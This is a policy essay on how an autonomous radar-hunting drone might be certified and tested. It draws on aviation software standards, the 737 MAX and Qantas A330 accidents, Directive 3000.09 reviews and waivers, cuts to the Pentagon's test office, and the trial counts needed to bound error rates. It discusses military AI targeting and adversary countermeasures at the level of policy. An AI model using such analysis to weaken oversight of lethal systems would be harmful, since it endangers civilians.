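A real network can have millions of weights, and nobody can tell what each one contributes. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, point out that every input uses every neuron, so a single test case can achieve 100 per cent coverage. They add that nobody can trace an individual weight to a requirement. A drone that uses a neural network to recognise radar trucks could therefore pass the coverage test with one test image, even if it would mistake a water tanker for a radar truck.

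### What a level A approval means

A level A approval means that the developers met DO-178C's objectives and that the authority accepted their evidence. DO-178C states that a software level does not imply a failure rate and that safety engineers can't use it as one. Readers may still assume that someone has measured a failure rate, because tables often print "level A" beside "one in a billion".

There are good reasons to trust the process. Many software faults come from ambiguous requirements, coding slips and untested paths, and the objectives address all three. Certified flight software also has a good record, and its best-known failures have mostly involved faulty requirements rather than code. But that record comes from whole aircraft, flown by trained crews and corrected over decades, so it can't all be credited to certification.

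An accident over the Indian Ocean in October 2008 shows how much the other protections contribute. One of the three air-data units on a cruising Qantas Airbus A330 began sending false spikes in the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The flight-control software was designed to filter out such spikes, but it could not correctly filter spikes 1.2 seconds apart. It pitched the nose down twice, injuring at least 110 passengers and nine crew members. The pilots regained control and landed at Learmonth, Western Australia.

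Australian investigators used the flight recordings to reconstruct the fault, and Airbus rewrote the algorithm. The long service history of the A330 and the related A340 helped the investigators judge how rare the fault was, because they knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours. The flaw had passed certification, and three redundant air-data units didn't contain it, but the pilots prevented a crash.

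Redundancy works best when the backups don't share a weakness. The Boeing 777 has three primary flight computers, each containing three different kinds of processor. The FAA's *Q1 2026 Transport Airplane Issues List* (2026) includes a policy on using dissimilar designs in critical systems. Dissimilar software is harder to achieve than dissimilar hardware. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of the same program written separately, and different versions failed on the same inputs much more often than chance would predict. Adding a second copy of a drone's target-recognition network would help even less, since both copies would make the same mistakes.

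### The Boeing 737 MAX

The fatal error in the 737 MAX lay in Boeing's assumptions about sensors and pilots. The aircraft's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which changed how it handled when the nose was high. Boeing added a software function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser on the tail whenever the angle of attack became too steep. The aircraft had a sensor for this angle on each side, but MCAS used only one of them at a time.

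On 29 October 2018, the sensor in use on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the crew tried to raise it, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Another faulty reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 on 10 March 2019, and 157 people died.

Boeing had assessed the risk of MCAS activating by mistake. It classed the failure as major rather than catastrophic for ordinary flight, because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem within seconds and follow the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser. That classification allowed it to rely on one sensor. But the US National Transportation Safety Board found in September 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the stabiliser's movement without the sensor failure that could cause it. The test pilots therefore didn't get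 the false stall warning or the airspeed and altitude alerts that the accident crews faced. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

In the terms used for weapons testing, MCAS passed verification but failed validation. It lowered the nose when its sensor indicated a steep angle, as its requirements specified. More tests against those requirements would not have exposed the danger, but a realistic trial with an ordinary crew and a broken sensor might have.

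Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft in March 2019. The FAA allowed it to fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and limited how often it could activate. That year Congress also passed an aircraft certification law instructing the FAA to make manufacturers clearly document failure modes and pilot response times, which the FAA did in its revised safety guidance of 2024. Under the FAA's 2026 list, applicants may also have to state their assumptions about how crews will recognise a failure, how they will respond, and what they will already know.

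A weapon's certificate would depend on similar assumptions about people. For the radar-hunting drone, testers might assume that planners have chosen an area without civilian lorries, that their map is up to date, and that an operator will notice a fault within ten seconds. If nobody checks those assumptions, a drone that meets every written requirement can still kill the wrong people.

### Where machine learning stands in 2026

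The FAA says on its *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning that assuring the safety of such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". In its March 2026 list, the agency still puts machine learning in a category for which it has no standards or guidance, and it asks manufacturers planning to use the technology to contact it.

In practice, the FAA works case by case. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe its agreement with Collins Aerospace on a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes. Collins documented the network's design, operating conditions, training data and test results, and the FAA agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the rules. The function is rated level D, the lowest software level with any certification objectives, and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice.

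EASA published its first proposal on AI in November 2025, setting out general rules on assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or work with them. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments closed in March 2026 and that the agency had not published its responses as of September. A second proposal will apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) also released draft guidance that extends to operations in which the human user may be remote or absent.

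EASA's interim position is much narrower. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it will initially accept no machine learning in level A or B components, and in other components only models trained on labelled examples before installation. It wants evidence that the training and test data represent the intended conditions, and that the model performs well on new data and when inputs change slightly. In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) also warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough and asks whether the expected human role is realistic.

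A joint working group of EUROCAE and SAE International, a US-based engineering association, is writing a standard called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes a draft that goes no higher than level C and excludes models that keep learning in service. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. The group was then aiming to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives a target of 31 December 2026 and still lists the standard as a draft.

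Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is also concerned that the draft focuses on how developers build a model rather than on the finished model. The agency wants measurements such as the expected error and the confidence in that figure. This would be a significant change from the usual basis for trusting conventional software. If traceability and coverage reveal little about a network, the case for trusting it has to rest more on its measured performance, so the number and quality of the trials matter far more.

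A mistake in selecting a target can kill people, so target-selection software would rank near the top of aviation's scale. Neither regulator yet has an agreed way to certify a neural network at that level. An autonomous weapon that follows a fixed rule, such as homing on one radar frequency, avoids this problem because its developers can write, trace and test the rule in the usual way.

A supporter of certification can reply that weapons should not be held to the standard for airliners, because airlines can wait for better technology while soldiers may face an attack today. Mary Cummings asks only that a weapon do better than people. That is a reasonable standard for a weapon, but a drone could meet it by making fewer mistakes than soldiers and still fall far short of what aviation requires of flight-control software.

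### How far the comparison with aircraft holds

Flight-control engineers can state most of their requirements in numbers, such as how far an elevator should move for a given pull on the stick. A requirement for choosing targets can specify a radar's dimensions or signal frequency just as precisely, but it cannot specify every reason not to attack the radar, such as the presence of the villagers with the tow rope. The Warsaw landing shows that even a short rule about wheels and weight can fail to cover an important case.

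An aircraft also operates in an environment that engineers know well. Air obeys the same physics over every country, and manufacturers test for known hazards such as ice, lightning and radio interference. The FAA doesn't require a probability where circumstances vary too much. Its 2024 guidance exempts emergency-exit equipment from the usual calculation because too many factors can lead to an evacuation, and it accepts specific design features or reliability tests instead. A town in wartime is more like an evacuation than steady flight, so a weapons authority could follow this precedent and require particular safeguards without claiming to know the overall error rate.

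Airliners rarely face an opponent who studies their software to defeat it. Their surroundings do change, as when telephone companies introduced 5G services that could interfere with radio altimeters, which measure an aircraft's height above the ground. But the companies had announced their plans, and the FAA could order modifications. An enemy who learns that a drone identifies targets by a certain outline will change that outline without warning. Aviation deals with hostile interference, including hacking and satellite jamming, but the first edition of the machine-learning standard does not cover information security.

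Aircraft manufacturers and regulators also learn a great deal from aircraft in service. Airliners fly tens of millions of hours a year, carry recorders and usually return safely. Crashes are public, and investigators can examine the wreckage and tell every operator of the type what they found. A loitering munition flies once and destroys itself along with much of the evidence. If it hits a water tanker behind enemy lines, the military that launched it may mistakenly record that it destroyed a radar truck. Recordings and honest investigations would help, but they can't give a weapon used in a short war the service history of an airliner.

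The comparison works well for several parts of a weapon. A shell's fuze must not arm until the shell has left the gun and travelled a safe distance. The shell's acceleration and spin indicate that this has happened, and armies can test the fuze by firing thousands of rounds. US military rules require at least two independent safety features in a fuze and limit safety failures before arming to one in a million. Guidance software that steers to a fixed coordinate can also be tested much like an autopilot, provided the tests include jamming.

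An authority could therefore certify the radar-hunting drone's steering, navigation and arming, and a simple function that keeps it inside its assigned area, much as aviation authorities certify flight software. The software that decides whether the object below is a radar truck needs a different kind of evidence, and if it uses a neural network, much of that evidence has to come from trials.

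## How armed forces test an autonomous weapon and who can refuse it

In the United States, those trials take place under Directive 3000.09, which is also the source of the definition of an autonomous weapon. The Department of Defense issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The policy relies on tests and approvals. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explains that the 2012 version neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a "human in the loop". The revision kept that approach. If the US Army wanted the radar-hunting drone, senior officials would review it once before development and again before soldiers could use it, with most of the testing in between.

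### The first approval

Army planners would start by writing down what the drone must do. Under the directive, the under secretary for research and engineering oversees the drafting of "concrete, testable requirements" for every part of a weapon that doesn't use AI. For the drone, these would include requirements for range, navigation and the arming of the warhead.

Separate provisions cover the network that recognises radar trucks. The department's chief digital and AI officer issues guidance on testing it and helps turn the department's ethical principles for AI into requirements engineers can test. Under one principle, an AI system should have "explicit, well-defined uses", and testing should cover its safety and effectiveness within those uses.

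None of these provisions specifies an acceptable rate of wrong engagements. The directive mentions "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" only as something the department's research priorities should address. An engineer designing an airliner's controls can look up the limit on the probability of a catastrophic failure, but the drone's engineers would have to agree on a limit for wrong engagements with the officials overseeing the project.

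Once the preliminary design is complete, three officials must approve the drone before formal development can begin. They are the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. They check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets, and that the drone will finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask an operator for input. They also need to see a test plan and a preliminary legal review.

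A working group of officials from across the department prepares the file. Michael Horowitz, who was responsible for the policy when the department revised the directive, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the group would "put the paper package together" and that senior reviewers would still make the decision.

### From the laboratory to a mock enemy

The directive leaves most testing methods to guidance, such as the guidebook on autonomous systems that the Pentagon published in September 2025. Test teams generally begin with the cheapest trials. They might run the drone's software on thousands of recorded images, then connect its real camera and computer to a simulator, and later fly the drone over a range with an inert warhead.

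Simulation lets a team try far more combinations of light, dust, netting and traffic than it could stage outdoors, but the team has to check the simulator against real flights. Suppose the drone finds the radar truck in 41 of 60 approaches on the range. The engineers recreate the same 60 approaches in the simulator, and the drone finds the truck in 57. The simulator is missing something that matters on the range, perhaps heat haze or the way dust settles on a vehicle. Until the engineers find out what it is, even 100,000 simulated successes are weak evidence of how the drone will perform in real flights.

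Verification and validation continue through two kinds of trial. In *developmental tests*, engineers look for faults while they can still change the design. The directive requires these tests to include repeated attempts to hack the weapon and an analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning things the whole system does that nobody expected from its parts. In later *operational tests*, ordinary soldiers have to find, launch and supervise the drone as they would in war.

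The weapon has to work "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", so in an operational test of the drone, another unit would play the enemy and try to beat it. On the first day, its soldiers might hide the radars under netting. If the drone still found two of them, the soldiers might park a radar beside a row of water tankers, or fit a plywood antenna to an old lorry. If the soldiers had to follow a script, the test would be much less useful, because the drone's engineers could prepare for it.

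Even a unit free to choose its own tactics is limited by its imagination, its equipment, the weeks available on the range and the rules of the trial. For example, if safety officers forbid jamming near a civilian airport, the drone may never face the kind of interference it would meet on its first day in combat.

### The second approval

Before the Army can field the drone, three officials review it again. The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering, and the other two posts stay the same. This time the reviewers need results instead of plans. The drone must have been tested under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action. Operators must be able to understand its controls and switch its functions on and off, and the legal review must be complete.

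Two of the conditions concern what happens after approval. The testers must have shown that engineers can reprogram the drone quickly if it behaves in unintended ways, and the Army must have a system for noticing changes in the drone's surroundings, data or use that could cause failures. These conditions suggest that the department doesn't expect to find every problem in its trials.

The directive's definition of failure also allows some wrong engagements. It says that minimising failures means reducing their probability and consequences "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not avoiding risk by never attacking. This is reasonable, since a drone that never attacks is useless. But the three reviewers decide what level of error is acceptable, and the directive doesn't require them to publish the figure or their reasons.

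### Exemptions and waivers

Many weapons don't need the senior reviews. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are autonomous systems that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment. A weapon that defends a base or a crewed ship against sudden or massed attacks is also exempt if it targets equipment rather than people and an operator can stop it. The 2023 revision added a similar exemption for systems that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels. The directive doesn't apply at all to mines or cyber weapons.

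The radar-hunting drone fits none of these exemptions, because it searches for targets. A gun that shoots down such drones over an airbase would probably qualify for one. Exempt weapons must still undergo testing, but the ordinary purchasing system decides whether to approve them. That system may be speeding up. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued guidance in November 2026 aimed at the lengthy approval process for weapons that destroy drones.

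In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defense can waive both senior reviews. The waiver covers only the reviews, so the weapon must still be tested, but the officials who would have reviewed the test results before fielding no longer do so. The clause sets no time limit on the waiver and doesn't require anyone to carry out the missed reviews once the urgent need has passed.

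Under the Department of Defense's 2012 text, a waiver could not remove the legal review. The 2023 waiver clause omits that exception. Another paragraph still requires legal reviews for these weapons, so a lawyer could reasonably argue that the review is required even after a waiver, but the rule is no longer explicit.

### When a change requires new tests

After the first operational trials, the Army has to test any further change to the drone and make sure it hasn't weakened critical safety features. To judge how much testing to repeat, the Army can look at the weapon's *operating states*. The drone might have five: flying to its area, searching, checking a possible target, attacking and breaking off. A table called a *state transition matrix* records which states can follow which. For example, the drone may go from searching to checking and from checking to attacking, but never straight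 from searching to attacking.

If an update lets the drone resume its search after breaking off a dive, it adds a new transition, and the Pentagon's operational test director can require a new trial of the whole system. The method suits conventional software, where engineers can list the states. But if the engineers retrain the network that recognises radar trucks, the drone will have the same five states and transitions as before, even if it now mistakes a certain kind of lorry for a radar. The general duty to test changes still applies, but the matrix does not show that this change is dangerous.

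A modified drone also needs new senior reviews if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the reviewers approved. Sending a drone approved for the desert to a port city would clearly qualify, but it is less clear whether retraining its network to detect targets under a new kind of netting would. The working group can advise on such cases, but only if the Army asks.

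### Confidence in the weapon and judgment over its use

According to the 2012 text, testing and training "will ensure" that weapons work as expected against an adaptive enemy. In the 2023 text, the measures "will provide sufficient confidence" that they do. An official quoted by DoD ManTech called the revision as a whole "a clarification, not a major change". The first sentence of the testing section still includes the words "to ensure", so it would be a mistake to read the new phrase as a deliberate lowering of the standard.

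The new wording is more accurate because no finite set of trials can guarantee how a drone will behave in every battle. It also makes it easier to see that someone has to decide how much confidence is enough. The directive ties that decision to the possible consequences of a mistake but gives no scale. Aviation has a scale of five software levels, each with a fixed list of objectives.

The same policy paragraph requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which is a separate condition at both reviews. A drone that made no mistakes in its trials would still fail if its design didn't let commanders and operators exercise that judgment. The directive therefore doesn't claim that testing and certification can substitute for human judgment at the point of attack.

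A supporter of the claim can reply that "appropriate" is flexible enough to cover a commander's morning decision about where to send a very well-tested drone. If the reviewers accept that reading, nobody has to assess the particular truck before the drone attacks it. Official policy would then permit a weapon to operate without situational judgment and still count its use as governed by human judgment.

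### The British approach

The United Kingdom makes a firmer statement about human involvement than the United States. *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, published by its Ministry of Defence in 2022, rules out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". The phrase leaves about as much room for interpretation as the American one, because the involvement need not include someone watching the attack in real time.

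The ministry's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024) covers military AI in general, from office software to weapons. Each major part of the ministry must have a senior officer responsible for the ethical use of AI, and riskier projects need approval from more senior people. Unlike the American system, which reserves its special reviews for a defined class of weapons, the British approach could also cover a targeting program that doesn't fire weapons itself. But it relies more on officials judging the risk correctly at the start.

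British safety engineering also relies heavily on the *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The drone's developers would have to hand over their trial results and explain why the trials supported the conclusion that it is safe. This makes hidden assumptions easier to challenge for anyone willing to do so.

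In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work largely as paperwork. The Ministry of Defence then set up the Military Aviation Authority, a regulator separate from the people who buy and operate aircraft. It decides whether a military aircraft is fit to fly, but that decision doesn't cover whether the aircraft can choose the right target.

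### What the Pentagon's testers can refuse

Congress had similar doubts about people judging their own projects when it created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, in 1983. One of the best-known troubled weapons of the time was the Army's Sergeant York, a pair of radar-guided guns on a tank chassis, designed to protect armoured units from planes and helicopters. Its computer could pick out and rank targets for the crew. According to accounts of a 1982 demonstration, the guns swung towards the stand where the visiting officers sat.

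The new office oversaw further trials in 1985. Its first director, John Krings, concluded that the gun did not protect friendly forces adequately in simulated combat. That August, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled the programme after the government had spent about $1.8 billion.

Krings could not have cancelled it himself, and his successors can't cancel a weapon either. By law, the director reports to the defense secretary and to Congress, and a major programme must complete operational testing before it moves to full production. The director can reject an inadequate test plan and report that a weapon failed. The table shows how these powers would combine with those in Directive 3000.09 if the drone were on the office's oversight list.

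| Official | Role | Power to stop the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Three senior reviewers | Approve development and later fielding | Each can block it, unless the deputy secretary waives the review |
| Operational test director | Approves the operational test plan and assesses the results | Can reject the plan, but has no vote on fielding |
| General counsel | Coordinates the legal review | Has no vote, but the reviewers need a completed legal review |
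| Deputy secretary of defense | Considers requests for waivers | Can refuse a waiver, which leaves the reviews in place |

The test director has a representative on the working group that prepares the reviewers' file. But the three people who decide at the fielding review are responsible for policy, acquisition and the military's needs, and testing is not a main job for any of them.

There is a good argument for having testers measure a weapon's error rate and officials decide whether to accept it. A tester can establish, for example, that a drone mistakes lorries for radars in 3 per cent of its attacks. Officials who answer for the whole war effort should decide whether that is acceptable, given the enemy, the alternatives and the consequences of waiting. This works only if the tester has the people and data to measure the error rate, and if the officials can't avoid hearing about it.

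### The cuts of May 2025

On 27 May 2025, Hegseth ordered the test office to drop functions the law didn't require and to reduce its civilian staff. The Government Accountability Office examined the results in *Weapon Systems Testing*, published on 30 June 2026.

News reports differ on the size of the cut, partly because some included military staff. The GAO's figures cover civilians, including administrators. According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*, the GAO found that the office had 126 civilian positions before the order, of which 106 were filled, and 30 afterwards. The office therefore lost 96 positions and 76 working civilians, about 72 per cent of its civilian staff.

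Its workload fell too, but by less. The oversight list had 173 programmes in May 2025, and the office later removed 90, some because they had been cancelled or merged with others and some because it decided it no longer needed to oversee them. If it added no others, the number of programmes per civilian rose from about 1.6 to 2.8.

Hegseth defended the cuts by saying that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that slowed the delivery of good weapons to troops. He expected the cuts to save $300 million a year. A defender could add that the Army, Navy and Air Force have their own test organisations, which carry out most operational trials, so the central office partly rechecks other testers' work. People can also die if delays force soldiers to fight without a weapon that works. The GAO accepted that the changes had streamlined some processes.

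But the services test weapons they want to buy, which is why Congress wanted an outside check. The GAO found that the remaining staff had taken on more programmes than they could handle, sometimes in fields they didn't know. Breaking Defense reports that electronic warfare was one of the gaps. That gap would be serious for the radar-hunting drone, because an overseer who doesn't understand jamming may not notice that a test plan left out the most likely way to defeat the drone. A halt to a support contract also disrupted the office's access to test data for about two months.

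Much of this evidence comes from the office's own staff, who might be expected to oppose cuts to it. The GAO's published findings describe a greater risk of fielding weapons with undocumented faults but don't identify a weapon in which this has happened. However, the fall in staff is on record, and a missed fault would be hard to document because nobody would have found it.

The $300 million in savings is only about 0.03 per cent of the president's request for the Defense Department's main spending bill, which the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* puts at about $1.07 trillion. The Sergeant York alone cost six times as much as the savings, even before adjusting for inflation. Liang reports that the administration has nevertheless proposed cutting the test office's budget by two-thirds for 2027.

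Some weapons could also escape the office's oversight altogether. The Pentagon increasingly uses the "middle tier of acquisition", a faster route for developing and fielding equipment, and test officials told the GAO that the services might use it to avoid certain testing requirements. Directive 3000.09 requires testing whichever route the Army chooses, but if the drone isn't on the oversight list, the Army could run its trials without the central office checking them. In a letter, the GAO asks Congress to consider whether it needs to require such oversight explicitly, and whether the director has enough authority over staffing.

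### A new order from the White House

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed memorandum NSPM-11, which Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes as a shift from putting governance first to putting speed first. The White House told agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to the rapid use of AI. It also gave the defense secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, with annual reviews after that, and 120 days to submit standard methods for testing national security AI.

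Those deadlines fell on 3 September and 3 October. No updated directive appears to have been published by early December, so its effect on testing is unknown. A law passed in 2023 requires the department to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, but that wouldn't necessarily make the changes public. Some of the testing methods may also stay secret, since the memorandum calls for publication only "where appropriate".

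The memorandum separates reliability from robustness, which would complicate writing the update. Robustness includes maintaining performance outside the intended conditions, so testers would also have to fly the desert drone over snow. If the drone detects that the scene is unfamiliar and attacks nothing, it has failed to maintain its performance, but it has done what most people would want. A test that counted only destroyed radars would give a higher score to a more dangerous drone that attacked anyway. The update could avoid this by specifying separately how a weapon should behave outside its approved conditions.

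NSPM-11 also calls for controllability, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". It doesn't specify whether a person must do this during an attack or engineers may do it between attacks. The second reading would suit someone who believes testing and certification can replace human judgment at the point of attack. Tan argued in July that the update should also revise the directive's definitions.

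The department is creating an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its scattered drone programmes together. The command is due to begin work by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Hegseth wants it to have powers like those of a military service. Under the 2023 directive, the existing services, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies are mainly responsible for testing autonomous weapons. If the new command can develop its own weapons, the update will need to specify who tests them and who checks that work.

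### What Congress has proposed

The Senate Armed Services Committee would put much of the testing system into law through the defence bill for 2027. According to Liang, the committee's text would codify the senior reviews and set criteria for verification, validation, testing and evaluation. Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and the weapon would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The test office would be responsible for making sure that these weapons work as expected in realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy. It would have to do this large job with 30 civilians and, under the administration's plans, a third of its former budget.

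The committee also wants a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Airlines learn a great deal from incidents in which nobody dies, and armed forces could use the repository to learn about autonomous weapons in the same way. If an operator stopped the drone from diving into a water tanker, engineers could look for similar errors in other units' reports. But when nobody is watching a drone, few of its near misses get reported. MeriTalk reports that the House committee's version has a related programme for reporting incidents and vulnerabilities in the department's AI systems.

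The same bill, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), has provisions that could favour faster testing, including a section on an alternative testing pathway for selected programmes. A shorter route can make sense for a cheap drone that engineers improve every few months, provided its trials still include an opposing force that is trying to win.

*House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reports that Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's version of the bill in July over the war in Iran, and that the House passed its own version the following week by 216 votes to 212. In September, the watchdog group POGO (2026) expected negotiators to work from the House bill and the Senate committee's text. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared those two versions in mid-October. Unless Congress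 enacts the Senate committee's provisions, the reviews will continue to rest on a directive that the Pentagon can rewrite without a vote.

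## How many trials it takes to prove a low error rate

Suppose the radar-hunting drone flies 50 trials without a wrong engagement. A drone that attacks the wrong object in 2 per cent of its encounters would do the same about 36 per cent of the time, so the result doesn't rule out a 2 per cent error rate. Testers can calculate which error rates a clean record does rule out.

### The bound for a perfect record

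Let p be the drone's chance of a wrong engagement in one encounter. Its chance of avoiding one is 1 − p, and if the trials are independent, its chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. Testers usually want n to be large enough that a drone with an unacceptable rate p would have at most a 5 per cent chance of such a record:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

Solving for n gives:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. Since ln(0.05) is about −3, the answer is roughly 3/p.

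| Error rate to rule out | Clean trials needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in a billion per hour | about 3 billion hours, or some 342,000 years |

The last row shows aviation's limit for catastrophic failures. By the same formula, 50 flights without an error rule out only error rates above 5.8 per cent.

A trial counts only if the drone has a chance to make the mistake, so a flight over empty desert, with nothing to hit by accident, doesn't count. The 95 per cent means that a drone with an error rate at the limit would fail the test at least 95 times in 100. It is not the chance that a drone that passed is under the limit, because if an army tested only drones over the limit, every drone that passed would still be over it.

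### What a single failure changes

One wrong engagement in 299 trials raises the upper bound from 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent. To show a rate below 1 per cent despite one failure, the army needs 473 trials, and with two failures it needs 628.

The army has to decide before testing how many failures it will permit. Suppose it plans 299 trials with no failures permitted, sees one failure, and then flies another 174 to reach 473. A drone with a true error rate of 1 per cent can now pass with either no failures in 299 trials or one in 473, so its chance of passing rises from 5 per cent to about 7.6 per cent.

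A test that allows no failures also rejects many weapons that meet the limit. A drone with an error rate of 0.5 per cent, half the limit, would complete 299 trials without a failure only about 22 per cent of the time. Its manufacturer would have good reason to ask for a longer test that permits a few failures.

### A weapon that hunts armoured vehicles

Testers of a hypothetical weapon that searches for tanks and other armoured vehicles list ten conditions that might confuse it: night, smoke, rain, snow, decoys, netting, jamming, burning wrecks, civilian traffic and nearby buildings. Each condition is either present or absent, which makes 2^10, or 1,024, combinations. Running 299 clean trials in each would take 306,176 trials. At 20 trials a day, this would take 42 years.

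The testers could instead spread 299 trials at random over all the combinations, but at least 725 combinations would then get no trial, and the result would support only a claim about the average error rate. Suppose all the combinations are equally common and the weapon attacks the wrong vehicle every time it meets one particular combination. It would be wrong in every encounter on a night when that combination prevailed, but its average error rate would be about 0.1 per cent, and it would pass the 299 random trials about three times in four.

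Even an extremely good weapon would probably make a mistake somewhere in the full programme. A weapon that erred once in 100,000 encounters would make about three errors on average in 306,176 trials, and its chance of a clean record in every combination would be below 5 per cent. In practice, engineers treat results in one combination as evidence about similar ones. If the weapon does well on rainy days and dry nights, they expect it to do well on rainy nights. This saves many trials, but it relies on an assumption about how the weapon works that the skipped trials would have tested.

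### Telling a weapon from a crew

Mary Cummings's standard, that a weapon should do better than people, requires trials of people too. Suppose crews attack the wrong object in 2 per cent of encounters and the weapon does so in 1 per cent. Researchers commonly design such a comparison with 5 per cent significance, meaning a 5 per cent chance of finding a difference when none exists. They also ask for 80 per cent power, an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The number of trials on each side is then:

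n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98) / (0.02 − 0.01)²

If the weapon's true error rate is 1 per cent and the crews' is 2 per cent, testers would need about 2,300 trials of each to detect the difference, and would expect about 23 errors from the weapon and 46 from the crews. If the crews' true rate were 1.2 per cent instead, each side would need about 43,000 trials, because the gap would be only a fifth as wide.

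A comparison with 2,300 trials per side is affordable for an important weapon, but it again measures only an average. Repeating it for all 1,024 combinations would take about 4.7 million trials.

### Why testing can't confirm extremely low rates

In 1993, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center set out the limits of testing for safety-critical software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. At that failure rate, engineers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would wait an average of 114 years.

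Even if engineers fix each fault they find, plot how fast the failure rate falls, and extend the line, they can still face an impractically long wait to meet the target. Butler and Finelli tried this method with data on six programs. In one, the chance of failure per input had fallen from 98 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent by the sixth recorded stage of debugging. The trend suggested that engineers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the target, and that the last would take about 340,000 years to appear.

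Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found the same pattern in test records from a command-and-control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the software less.

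They also warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one, so engineers can't simply count the clean trials they ran before the repair. If the drone's engineers retrain its network after every wrong engagement, they may never collect 299 clean trials of the same network.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that act rarely and that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing could be enough for the same one-in-a-billion target. A drone seldom decides to attack, but its inputs are not rare, because its camera supplies many images a second and any of them could set off an attack. Engineers can run recorded scenes through its software quickly, but someone also has to establish the right answer for each scene, which can take far longer.

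Both papers concern extreme reliability, and neither argues that software can't achieve it. Proving an error rate below one in 100 or one in 1,000 is much easier, as long as the weapons authority can say which conditions the rate applies to.

### The driverless-car record

Driverless cars are the best available example of a machine building up a large safety record in public. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 paper by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied the zero-failure formula to them. The American death rate from crashes was 1.09 per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to do this. Showing that the cars were 20 per cent safer, with 80 per cent power, would take 11 billion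 miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet.

The fleet of 100 cars now looks small. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message to a mailing list for safety engineers, considers a fleet of 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day on 250 days a year. They would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Kalra and Paddock calculated that this distance is enough to estimate the death rate to within 20 per cent.

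Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. Its figures imply about three crashes that caused serious injury or death, compared with about 58 for human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas. Chance can't plausibly explain a difference that large. Kalra and Paddock estimated that it would take 161 million miles to show a 20 per cent reduction in injuries, and Waymo has passed that distance.

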